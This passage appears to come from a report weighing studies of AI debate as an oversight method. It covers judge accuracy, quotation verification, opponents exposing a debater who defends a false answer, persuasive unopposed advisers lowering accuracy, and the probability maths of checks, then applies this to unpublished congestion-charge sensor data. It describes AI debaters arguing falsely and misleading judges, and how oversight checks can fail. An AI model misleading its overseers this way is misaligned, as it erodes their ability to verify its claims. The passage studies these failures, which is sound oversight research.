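Judges ended up closest to the truth when two sides argued and software verified their quotations. Verification may have helped, because a debater defending a false answer can't invent a verified quotation and its opponent can produce the passage it left out. But the studies also used different questions and judges, so comparing them can't show whether verification explains the result. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept 21 of the original 30, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges each saw a single question.

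Comparisons within a study are more reliable. They show that hearing an opponent helps judges when the adviser is wrong half the time, and that a more persuasive adviser without an opponent makes judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Elasky and others in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Michael and colleagues analysed errors and found that the honest side also has to argue well, so a developer should not pair a strong model's defence with a weak model's critique.

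Judges can also do better when arguments point them to something they can check themselves, as when a critique of code names the faulty line. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim passes each check 40% of the time, and the checks are independent, it passes three checks only about 6% of the time. A check adds nothing, however often raters repeat it, if they nearly always get it wrong or if every claim passes it.

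The unpublished sensor data about the congestion charge meet few of these conditions. Debaters could not quote the data, software could not verify a quotation, and neither side would know more than the raters unless one of the models had seen the figures in training. Carro and colleagues' judges also had no text, and they were wrong 42% of the time even though they were listening to a model that knew the subject.
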